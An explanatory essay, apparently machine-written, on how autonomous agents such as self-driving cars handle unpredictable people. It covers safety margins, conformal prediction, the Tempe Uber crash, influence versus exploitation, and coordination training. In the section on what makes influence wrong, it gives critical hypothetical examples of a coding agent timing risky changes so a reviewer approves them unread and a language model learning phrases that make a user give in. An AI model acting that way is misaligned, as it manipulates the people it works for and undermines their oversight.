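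In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) designed a test that measures how unusual a person's behavior would be if the agent's model of her were right. At each moment, the model gives a probability for every action she could take. The agent uses those probabilities to generate imaginary histories of her behavior. It then scores her real history and the imaginary ones, for example by how close each chosen action came to being the most likely one. If the model would produce a score as extreme as the real one less than 1% of the time, the agent rejects the model.

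Using several scores helps because a single score can miss errors in the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that someone will turn left on Mondays and right on Tuesdays, and she does the opposite. A score that only compares the total numbers of left and right turns would show no error.

In simulations with randomly generated behavior, most versions of the test were correct nearly 100% of the time, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds. Against players who adapted to the agent, the test still rarely rejected a correct model, but it often failed to reject a wrong one. The test uses only the other player's responses to what the agent happens to do, so a model can pass even if it is wrong about everything the agent hasn't tried. When the agent acted at random, it tried more things, and the test rejected many more of the wrong models.

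Caution limits what an agent can learn about people. A car that always leaves a large gap collects no data on how drivers respond to a small one. Its model of drivers may pass every test for years, then fail when engineers let the car leave slightly smaller gaps. Testing small gaps on real drivers would expose them to the risk that the margin is meant to prevent.

Speed is also a problem, because the simulations ran for 10,000 steps and a merge takes only a few seconds. The test seems better suited to a household robot or a coding assistant that deals with the same person every day.

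Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent that has rejected its model fall back on a default such as a "maximin" strategy, which maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself. In the merge game, this strategy guarantees only 0.03 more than steady yielding, and an agent using it occasionally hits a person who always goes, so steady yielding is the better default.

### A following distance that needs no forecast

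A car can also keep a margin without predicting what a particular driver will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules are meant to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from common-sense rules such as "Do not hit someone from behind."

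For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and it then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it responds, the third is how far it travels while braking, and the last is how far the front car travels before it stops.

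Suppose both cars are doing 20 meters per second (45 mph). Let ρ be half a second, a be 2 meters per second squared, b be 4 and B be 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 meters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that follows the rule never hits the one in front if the assumptions hold. The rule requires the rear car to respond within time ρ whenever the gap falls below d, and then to brake at a rate of at least b. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so a distance that is safe at both moments is safe in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to confirm that the front-to-back rule prevents collisions within the model.

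The proof assumes that the driver in front never brakes harder than B and never goes backward. But many cars can brake at nearly 10 meters per second squared on a dry road, and drivers do reverse into parking spaces or roll back on hills. If the driver in the example braked at 10, a car 40.4 meters behind could, at worst, hit her at 6 meters per second, or about 14 mph.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance |
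|---|---|
| 6 | 32.0 m |
| 8 | 40.4 m |
| 10 | 45.4 m |
| No limit | 65.4 m |

If a self-driving car must allow for anything other drivers might do, it has to treat everything ahead as a wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and that a car could avoid every conceivable accident only by staying in the parking lot. They want regulators to decide what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

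That partly answers the objection that people never agreed to machines' conventions, since a regulator's limit would have the same standing as traffic law. But a woman who brakes at 10 because a child has run into the road has done nothing wrong, and she still gets hit. The formula also gives her the same distance whether she has been driving steadily or swerving for the past mile. A designer could fix this by raising B when confidence in the human model drops.

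### Margins based on past errors

Neither a regulator's limit nor a value of β gives an error rate that anyone has checked against real people. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, tries to supply one. An engineer records N encounters and, for each, measures the largest distance between where the software expected the pedestrian to be and where she really was. The engineer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

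k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the failure rate that the engineer will accept. With 99 encounters and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7 meters, the car adds 0.7 meters to its usual clearance.

If the next pedestrian is the same sort as the others, she has at least a 90% chance of staying within 0.7 meters of her predicted path. Her error is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those are inside the margin. The engineer doesn't have to know anything about how people walk. The margin is valid even if the predictor is bad, though it will be larger.

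However, the guarantee is an average over encounters. A margin could hold for 95% of adults and 30% of children and still hold for 90% of pedestrians overall if few of them were children. Guaranteeing a low failure rate also takes a lot of data. With fewer than 99 encounters, the method can't guarantee 99%, and the margin becomes infinite.

The bigger difficulty is that people behave differently when the car does. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Suppose the engineer records pedestrians around a slow, cautious car and calculates a small margin. With that margin, the car drives closer to people, they react differently, and the recorded errors no longer apply.

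Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moved away from an approaching car, and deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. They aimed for a margin that would hold 90% of the time, but when they calculated it only once, it almost never held. When they recalculated it after every round of driving, it also failed badly at first and recovered only once the car's behavior had settled. A failed margin did not necessarily mean that the car hit the pedestrian.

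Their repair is to add an allowance for how much the next change in the car's driving could alter the pedestrian's path. If recent errors call for a margin q that is smaller than the old margin r, the new one is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ, which has to be below 1, measures how strongly a change in the margin feeds back into her behavior. If the old margin is 2 meters, recent errors call for 0.8, and κ is 0.5, the car cuts its margin to 1.2 meters and then collects new data before cutting it again. In the simulation, this kept the margin valid throughout. It settled at about 0.78 meters, compared with 0.54 for the margin that had stopped working.

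The engineer has to know κ, or a safe upper limit for it, and has to start with a wide enough margin. The mathematics also assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in what a pedestrian does. That assumption is reasonable for how far she steps aside, but much less so for whether she decides to cross.

In a second experiment, the same researchers flew a simulated drone among five others that had learned to avoid collisions by training together. Every method avoided all collisions, including the ones that had failed with the pedestrian. The five drones had learned to expect careful neighbors, so small changes in one drone's behavior hardly affected them. A company that trains agents with their own copies, and tests its safety margins only among them, could easily conclude that those margins are safe around people.

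Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, take a simpler approach to the same problem. They recalculate the margin, let the other agents respond, and repeat until nothing changes. In simulations with two or three agents, this improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But their target probability applies only to the final margin, so people who meet the car earlier are less protected. The process is also guaranteed to settle only if each round of changes is smaller than the one before, and a driver who learns to cut into a cautious car's gaps might keep adapting for years.

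Other methods adjust the margin during the encounter. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts a robot's caution to how uncertain the person's behavior is. The filter draws on a form of conformal prediction that recalibrates as conditions change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the guarantees of such methods can hold only on average over time. A margin may be right 90% of the time over a year and still fail repeatedly in the days after people change their habits.

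### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows what can happen when a person does something that the software's model does not include.

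The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to avoid hitting her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
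| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that had just appeared, even though she had been moving steadily toward the vehicle's lane for several seconds.

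Uber's software also assumed that an object it couldn't identify would stay where it was, whereas Fisac and colleagues' drone widens its forecast when a person's movements don't fit its model. The repeated changes of classification were a clear sign that the software's model didn't fit, and a car that widened its margin in response would have begun to slow down. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was roughly 50 meters away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's limits on how sharply it could brake.

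By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time without braking harder than its software allowed. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The software sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat as its safety margin. She had been looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking system on. The car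 missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as allowed even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

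## The case for acting on how people will respond

A driver who sees a car edging toward her lane will usually slow down or close the gap, so the car's actions partly determine hers. An agent relies on such responses to influence people, but makes little use of them if it simply yields or keeps its distance.

A self-driving car can respond to a human driver, influence her, or exploit her. It responds to her when it brakes because she is about to pull out. It influences her when it edges forward because that will probably make her wait. It exploits her when it cuts in because she looks timid, saving time by delaying her.

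Let V(a, h) be the agent's payoff when it does a and the person does h.

Responding: choose a to maximize V(a, h)

Influencing: choose a to maximize V(a, h(a))

A responding agent treats the human's action as fixed, while an influencing agent treats it as depending on what the agent does. An exploiting agent solves the same problem as an influencing agent. The two differ in what happens to the human's payoff, which appears in neither formula.

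Game theorists often use "exploitation" without implying wrongdoing. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) is about playing as well as possible against opponents who may make mistakes. A poker player who folds too often has agreed to a contest in which others may profit from that, but a driver who brakes too readily hasn't agreed to let others take advantage of it.

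People influence each other all the time, by signaling, stepping up to a curb or catching someone's eye. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh criticizes the self-driving industry for usually treating people as disturbances, like moving obstacles. An agent affects the people around it whether or not it plans to, and if it ignores those effects, it will also misinterpret what people do. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a car traveling at 20 meters per second with a driver behind it who wanted to go 25. From watching her, the car estimated that she wanted to go 19.9, because it didn't account for the fact that it was holding her up.

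### Planning around the driver's best reply

The best-known method comes from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They treat an encounter as a leader-follower game, in which the car picks a plan and the driver picks her best reply to it:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

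Here x is the positions and velocities of both cars, u_R is the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H is the driver's. R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's rewards. The first line gives the driver's best reply to any plan the car might choose. The second gives the plan that earns the car the highest reward, given that reply. The car carries out the first step of that plan, observes what the driver did, and plans again.

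The researchers estimated R_H from one person's driving in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that best explains a person's behavior. Their reward function combined speed, heading, position in the lane and distance from other cars.

Suppose the car merges g meters ahead of a driver, who can add h meters to the gap by braking. She wants a gap of 10 meters but dislikes braking, so her cost is

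h² + (10 − g − h)²

Her best reply is h = (10 − g)/2, so she makes up half of any shortfall from 10 meters. If the car merges 4 meters ahead of her, she adds 3, making the gap 7 meters. A car that ignored her reaction would predict a gap of only 4 meters. The real planner does the same kind of calculation for whole sequences of movements.

The method assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do and that she doesn't try to influence it in return. Sadigh and colleagues argue that this is reasonable over a few moments, because people don't work out game-theoretic strategies while driving.

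They tested it with ten licensed drivers in a simulator. In one condition, the car's reward depended only on its own speed and safety. In the other, the reward also depended on whether the car had a particular effect on the driver.

| What the car was rewarded for | What it did | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the driver down | Merged in front of her | Drove significantly slower |
| Moving her to one side | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the intended side |
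| Getting her to cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first significantly more often |

The optimization produced these maneuvers without anyone programming them, and they worked even though real drivers didn't behave exactly as the model predicted. In the last case, the car used its influence to let the other driver go ahead, so influence needn't serve only the car. But the study measured only whether the car produced the intended reaction, not whether drivers were better off or whether the effect would last once they were used to the car.

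A planner that optimizes only for its own goal may not be the best at reaching it. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, recruited 21 people for a simulation in which a person and a self-driving car each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended. They varied how the car divided weight between its own goal and the person's.

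| Weight on the car's own goal | People who missed their lane | Cars that missed their lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The car did better when it gave some weight to the person's goal, probably because the selfish planner predicted that people would help it when they were busy with their own merge. (Bansal and colleagues argue that their selfish planner is equivalent to the leader-follower method in this task, but they didn't run the original program.) The car with no goal of its own did worst. Its objective didn't favor any lane, so it wandered, and people rated it the least considerate.

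### What committing to go does in the merge game

In the merge game, an agent can commit to going, for example by accelerating until it obviously can't stop. A person who sees this does best to give way, since that is worth 1 to her and a crash costs her 100. Let e be the share of people who fail to give way, perhaps because they are looking elsewhere or have committed to going themselves. Committing is then worth

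3(1 − e) − 100e = 3 − 103e

to the agent. If it had yielded to a person who goes, it would have earned 1. Committing is better for the agent only if e is below 2/103, or about 1.9%. The combined payoff is

4(1 − e) − 200e = 4 − 204e

compared with 4 if the agent yields and she goes.

| What the agent does | Agent gets | Person gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields, and she goes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Commits, and everybody gives way | 3 | 1 | 4 |
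| Commits, and 1% don't give way | 1.97 | −0.01 | 1.96 |
| Commits, and 1.94% don't give way | 1 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

Even when it works perfectly, committing only moves 2 points from the person to the agent, and any failure reduces their joint payoff. The agent still comes out ahead until almost all of the joint payoff is gone, so an agent that maximizes its own payoff would keep committing long after it had stopped being worthwhile for the two of them together.

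If both cars would otherwise have waited, they would have earned nothing. Both then benefit if the agent goes and the human driver lets it, since she gains 1 and the agent gains 3. This is the best argument for influence at a merge, because somebody has to break the standoff. But the agent earns the same 3 if it pushes in front of somebody who was about to go, so its own reward gives it no reason to prefer breaking a standoff.

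### Clearing lanes to fit more cars on the road

Influence can also serve a public purpose. Self-driving cars can follow one another closely in a platoon, but not if human drivers are scattered among them. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, calculated how much space this wastes. In their example, a car is 4 meters long and usually leaves a gap of 30 meters, but a self-driving car behind another self-driving car needs a gap of only 11 meters.

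Suppose half the cars drive themselves. In random order, only a quarter of all cars are self-driving cars behind another one, so the average car takes up

4 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 30 = 29.25 meters

If all the self-driving cars are together, about half of all cars can use the short gap:

4 + 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 30 = 24.5 meters

The same road then holds about 19% more cars. For these distances, the gain can't exceed about 20% whatever the mix of cars, but Lazar and colleagues estimate that a 20% gain in capacity could halve congestion delays.

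To rearrange the traffic, the self-driving cars first move to their assigned lanes. If a human driver is behind one of them in a lane reserved for self-driving cars, that car slows down until the driver gets impatient and moves to the right. In simulations with 20 cars on two lanes, including simulated human drivers, this raised capacity, though usually by less than the theoretical maximum.

Everybody benefits from a road that holds more cars, including the drivers who have to move over. But the self-driving cars rearrange traffic by slowing some drivers down, and nobody tells those drivers why. Lazar and colleagues write that the method can "manipulate" what human-driven cars do. A road authority could probably get much of the benefit with signs reserving a lane for self-driving cars. By the researchers' formula, once the lanes are sorted on a three-lane road, closing the remaining gaps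 adds at most about 6% to its capacity.

Self-driving cars can also reduce congestion by delaying their own passengers. Sadigh describes simulations in which some of them took longer routes to relieve the busiest roads. The average delay was a quarter of that in the worst case, where everybody chose a route selfishly. Passengers can agree to this in return for a lower fare, but a driver stuck behind a deliberately slow car has no such choice.

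### Finding out who will give way

An agent that can't predict a person may be able to find out what she will do by making a small, reversible move and watching her reaction. Suppose 70% of drivers at the merge will wait if the agent edges forward, and will also wait if it doesn't. The other 30% go regardless. If the agent always yields, it earns 0.3 on average, and the drivers earn 0.9. If it edges forward and reads every driver correctly, it earns

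0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4

and the drivers earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. Both sides gain because the agent has ended the standoffs without getting in anybody's way.

Suppose the agent misreads a share m of the drivers who go regardless, and crashes into them. Its average payoff falls to 2.4 − 30.3m and theirs to 1.6 − 30.9m. The drivers do worse than under constant yielding once m exceeds about 2.3%, but the agent still does better until m reaches about 6.9%. If its designers judge it by its own payoff, the agent could therefore keep probing at an error rate that harms the drivers.

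Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had a car probe by giving it a bonus for learning about the driver:

reward = usual reward + λ × (H before − H after)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the car assigns equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted, H is 1 bit. Once it assigns 90% to either one, H is about 0.47 bits. The weight λ sets how much the car will give up to reduce this uncertainty.

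In a simulator study, eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. An autonomous car nudged toward their lane, braked lightly in front of them or inched into an intersection. It estimated their attention more accurately than a car that only observed them, and it backed off when they were distracted. But in the researchers' experiments, the basic reward for safety and progress sometimes let the autonomous car get dangerously close to the driver's car or hit it.

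Wang and colleagues used probing to correct the mistake about the driver stuck behind a slower car. After 50 seconds, the probing car estimated that she wanted to drive at 23.6 meters per second, much closer to the true 25. Troublingly, once it had learned that she wanted to go faster, it slowed down and blocked her until she moved to the inner lane. Wang and colleagues present this as helping drivers who wouldn't think of changing lanes unless something was in their way. But this driver might have had a good reason to stay in her lane, such as an upcoming exit.

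*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines probing and influence with a limit on risk. For each way the other driver might behave, the car simulates 100 possible futures, and it rejects an action if the average penalty across the five worst is too high. At an intersection with no right of way, the car made small forward movements, which the simulated driver took as a sign that the car was committed to going first.

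| | Success when merging | Average time to merge | Success at the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakravarty and colleagues' method | 96% | 2.0 s | 94% |
| Best result from three earlier methods | 92% | 4.7 s | 88% |

These results come from 500 simulated runs per method in each setting, in which the human drivers always reacted predictably. Real drivers would probably cause more failures. The method did worst in dense, fast traffic, where the car sometimes failed to recognize an aggressive driver and crashed. The limit on risk couldn't prevent this because the car calculated the risk from its mistaken predictions.

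### Safe exploitation

Game theorists have a way to limit what an agent risks when it relies on a model of somebody. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays paper earns an average of 0.25 per round if this model is right, but loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors. If the agent plays paper a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random, it can expect to earn 0.025 per round if the model is right and to lose no more than 0.1 per round on average if it is wrong.

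Restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, makes this kind of compromise by assuming that the opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays to hurt the agent as much as possible. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), this can make an agent much harder to beat while only slightly reducing its winnings. For repeated games, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) set an explicit limit on how much the agent may risk, based on its model of the opponent and the match so far. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes agents that check each planned exploit against the best possible counterplay before using it.

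These methods work well when the model is wrong, but they protect only the agent. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the aim as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while guaranteeing at least the value of the game for the players "for themselves". In a contest such as poker, nobody expects a player to guarantee the opponent anything. *Safe Equilibrium* extends the approach to games in which the players share some interests, but its worst case is still the worst case for the agent.

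In the merge game, such a limit gives the person some protection because the agent also loses 100 in a crash. Suppose instead that the agent drives a heavy truck with nobody aboard, and its owner loses only 5 in a crash. The agent would then maximize its guaranteed payoff by going with probability 1/9, up from 1/104 in the original game. If the person always goes, the truck would hit her in one of every nine merges, even though the agent is taking no risk by this standard. With a risk allowance of a third of a point, it could hit her in one of every six. The calculation doesn't include the 100 she loses in each crash.

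### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, warned that cars were becoming more aggressive as their planners got better at predicting people's reactions. Their remedy is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. The car incurs a penalty for making the human driver worse off than she would be in a comparison case, such as a road without the car, but gets no reward for making her better off.

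In simulations, more courteous cars left bigger gaps and sometimes merged behind the other driver instead of in front. Human drivers seem to be courteous too. Sun and colleagues fitted two models, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 lane changes on a California highway. They tested both on another 53 lane changes, and the model with the term came closer to what the drivers did.

The driver who wants a 10-meter gap shows how the charge works and where it fails. Her inconvenience, if she brakes as expected, is (10 − g)²/2. Suppose that each extra meter of gap costs the car 6. Its best choice is then

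g = 10 − 6/λ

The car leaves 4 meters with λ at 1, 7 meters with λ at 2, and 9 meters with λ at 6. The gap helps even if she is looking at her phone and doesn't brake.

But suppose she is towing a trailer and needs 25 meters. In the car's model she needs only 10, so no value of λ, however large, will make the car leave her more than that. Sun and colleagues assumed that the car knows the driver's costs, and that assumption fails for a person the car can't model.

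How courteous a car seems also depends on the comparison used. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help, and the car keeps doing what it was already doing. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right across the path of a car going straight. Under either of the first two comparisons, the courteous car slowed down and let her turn. Under the third, it went first and incurred no penalty, because she would have had to wait for it anyway. By that standard, a car that has already committed to going ahead at a merge counts as perfectly courteous.

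### What makes influence wrong

Influence isn't wrong just because it makes somebody worse off. A driver who takes her turn where two lanes merge delays the car behind her but does nothing wrong. Influence can also be wrong without deception. If a car's policy is to always go first, that policy can be completely public, and people will give way because they understand exactly what will happen if they don't.

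A more plausible line between influence and exploitation depends on what the person could fairly expect. An agent exploits her when it gains by leaving her with less than the rules they share would have given her, whether it uses a threat, a false signal or a weakness of hers. A car that edges forward at a four-way stop when it is its turn is only making its intentions clear. If it edges forward out of turn because the other driver looks timid, it is exploiting her. A coding agent can influence a reviewer by pointing out the riskiest part of a change, but it exploits her if it saves risky changes for Friday evening, when she tends to approve them without reading them. A language model can exploit a user in much the same way, by learning which phrases make her give in.

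In encounters with no shared rule, such as the merge game, an agent can't claim the larger share just because it is better at predicting people. Going first helps the other driver if it breaks a standoff, but if she was about to go, it takes 2 points from her and puts them both at risk of a crash.

An agent that can't predict someone can also make a simpler check by asking what happens if she doesn't react at all. If a car inches forward and can still stop, an inattentive driver passes safely in front of it, but if the car has committed to the gap, she hits it. A car that brakes to push a driver out of its lane is relying on her to notice, so it should brake gently enough for an inattentive driver to cope. The agent can apply this test without knowing what she wants or how she usually drives.

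## The case for training agents that strangers can work with

An agent that yields, keeps a margin or predicts reactions may still have habits that nobody else shares. The fourth answer is to change the training so that the agent never picks up those habits. On this view, the other three answers deal only with the effects of the habits. An agent that follows "the car on the left goes" is unpredictable to drivers who don't know the rule. If it had learned "whoever got here first goes", most drivers could work with it, and neither side would have to predict much.

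Better training can fix problems on the agent's side, such as relying on a private code or failing to cope with a partner who does things its copies never do. Even then, a person may be hard to predict because she wants something the agent has no data on, or because she changes her behavior in response to the agent.

### Practicing with an imitation of people

The most direct approach is to let the agent practice with something that behaves like a person. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which became a standard test of cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. The game has five kitchens that pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and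 in another, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained a neural network to copy their moves. One agent then learned the game with this imitation as its partner. Others learned by self-play, or in a population of agents that all played with one another. The researchers first tested each agent with a human proxy, a second imitation trained on separate recordings. The agents trained without human data did very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a plain imitation of a human player. The agent trained with the first imitation did much better with the proxy.

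Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its lead was smaller than it had been with the proxy, probably because real people adapted to the other agents.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually played as if everyone would go around in one direction, and they kept colliding with the human player until she gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play agent waited at one pot for her to deliver its soup while she filled the other pot. An agent trained with an imitation of human play used both pots and could either lead or follow.

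The imitation was crude. In two kitchens it predicted people poorly, and the agent trained with it did worse there. Carroll and colleagues also considered the possibility that the imitation helped only because it was erratic and led the agent into more varied situations, and that its resemblance to a person didn't matter. They thought this unlikely, but later experiments gave it considerable support.

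### Other-Play and the shuffled levers

Recordings of people are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to do without them. Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play around the ten-lever game, where nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Other-Play changes what the agent maximizes:

π* = argmax of the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ is a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after the relabeling. In ordinary self-play, the agent can count on its partner to pull the exact lever it expects. Other-Play shuffles the partner's labels but leaves its reasoning the same.

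Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls its favorite among the nine. Shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays 0.9, but the partner's favorite could end up as any of the nine. The average payoff is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 when p is 0, about 0.25 when p is a half, and 0.9 when p is 1. The agent therefore always pulls the odd lever. It would do so even if that lever paid only 0.12, because that lever is so much easier to agree on.

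The same calculation works for the merge game. Suppose the road is symmetrical, so swapping left and right changes nothing, and the designer scores each merge by the two cars' combined payoff.

| Rule | Total with a copy | Total when the partner's labels are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| The car on the left goes | 4 | −48 |
| Each car goes at random, once in 52 merges | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The car that arrived first goes | 4 | 4 |

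With shuffled labels, the partner follows "right goes" half the time. The cars then either crash or both wait, for an average of −100. If nothing distinguishes the two cars, the best strategy is to go very rarely, which earns almost nothing. But shuffling left and right doesn't change who arrived first, so the cars can safely use arrival order. Human drivers use such cues too, which is a good reason to expect they could work with an agent trained this way.

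The designer lists the relabelings, and each agent sees the game through a randomly chosen one during training. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the card colors separately for each player. Agents trained by an existing self-play method averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Adding Other-Play barely changed the score with copies and raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which cards were safe to play raised it to 22.07.

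Twenty members of a board game club then took part in a small test. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, knowing nothing about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

Shuffling prevents only conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. One Other-Play agent used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example, a two-round lever game. The players lose a point whenever they fail to match, and each sees what the other chose in the first round. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Both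 rules work equally well under every relabeling, so one agent may learn to repeat and another to switch. When these two agents play together, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first. Most people would probably repeat, but the payoffs give an agent no reason to prefer repeating over switching.

The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. That is easy for cards and levers, but much harder for a busy junction.

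### Off-Belief Learning and moves taken at face value

A private code works only if the partner reads a hidden meaning into a move. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, trained agents not to do this. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed reference strategy, π₀, had chosen the moves. Usually π₀ picks moves at random. But when the agent plans ahead, it assumes that both players will play well from now on, using the strategy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action a is

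Q(a) = average over B of [reward for a + value of playing π₁ afterward]

where B is what the agent would believe about the hidden facts if π₀ had made all the earlier moves.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. If Alice acts at random, she is as likely to turn on the light for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing then earns him an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points, and Alice can work out that he does better to decline.

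| What Alice does | Value if Bob plays well from now on | Value if Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with the light | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ends the game | 1 | 1 |
| Removes the wall | 5 | −4.8 |

She removes the wall. The last column shows why she can't assume that Bob will act at random from now on. If she assumed that, she would end the game, because she couldn't rely on him to use what he saw.

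Ordinary self-play has many possible outcomes because each player's beliefs depend on the other's strategy, which is also changing. In Off-Belief Learning, beliefs depend only on π₀, which is fixed, so the agent can work backward from the last move and find a single answer at each step. Hu and colleagues proved that separate training runs with the same π₀ therefore lead to the same strategy, apart from learning errors.

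The proof applies only to games where players take turns. In the merge game both cars choose at once, so the designer has to put them in an order. The car placed second then treats the other car's choice as random. Going is worth −48.5 and yielding 0.5, so it yields. The car placed first expects this and goes. Together they earn the full 4, but only because their designers agreed on which car counts as first. If that is always the car on the left, the cars are again relying on a private rule.

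An agent that takes every move at face value misses information, because a sensible partner gives hints for a reason. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the first trained policy as the new π₀, so that the agent read a hint as coming from someone who shares useful facts. Each repetition, or level, adds another layer of interpretation. The next table gives average Hanabi scores, with a bot trained on human games used in place of people.

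| Training | With copies | With separately trained agents | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

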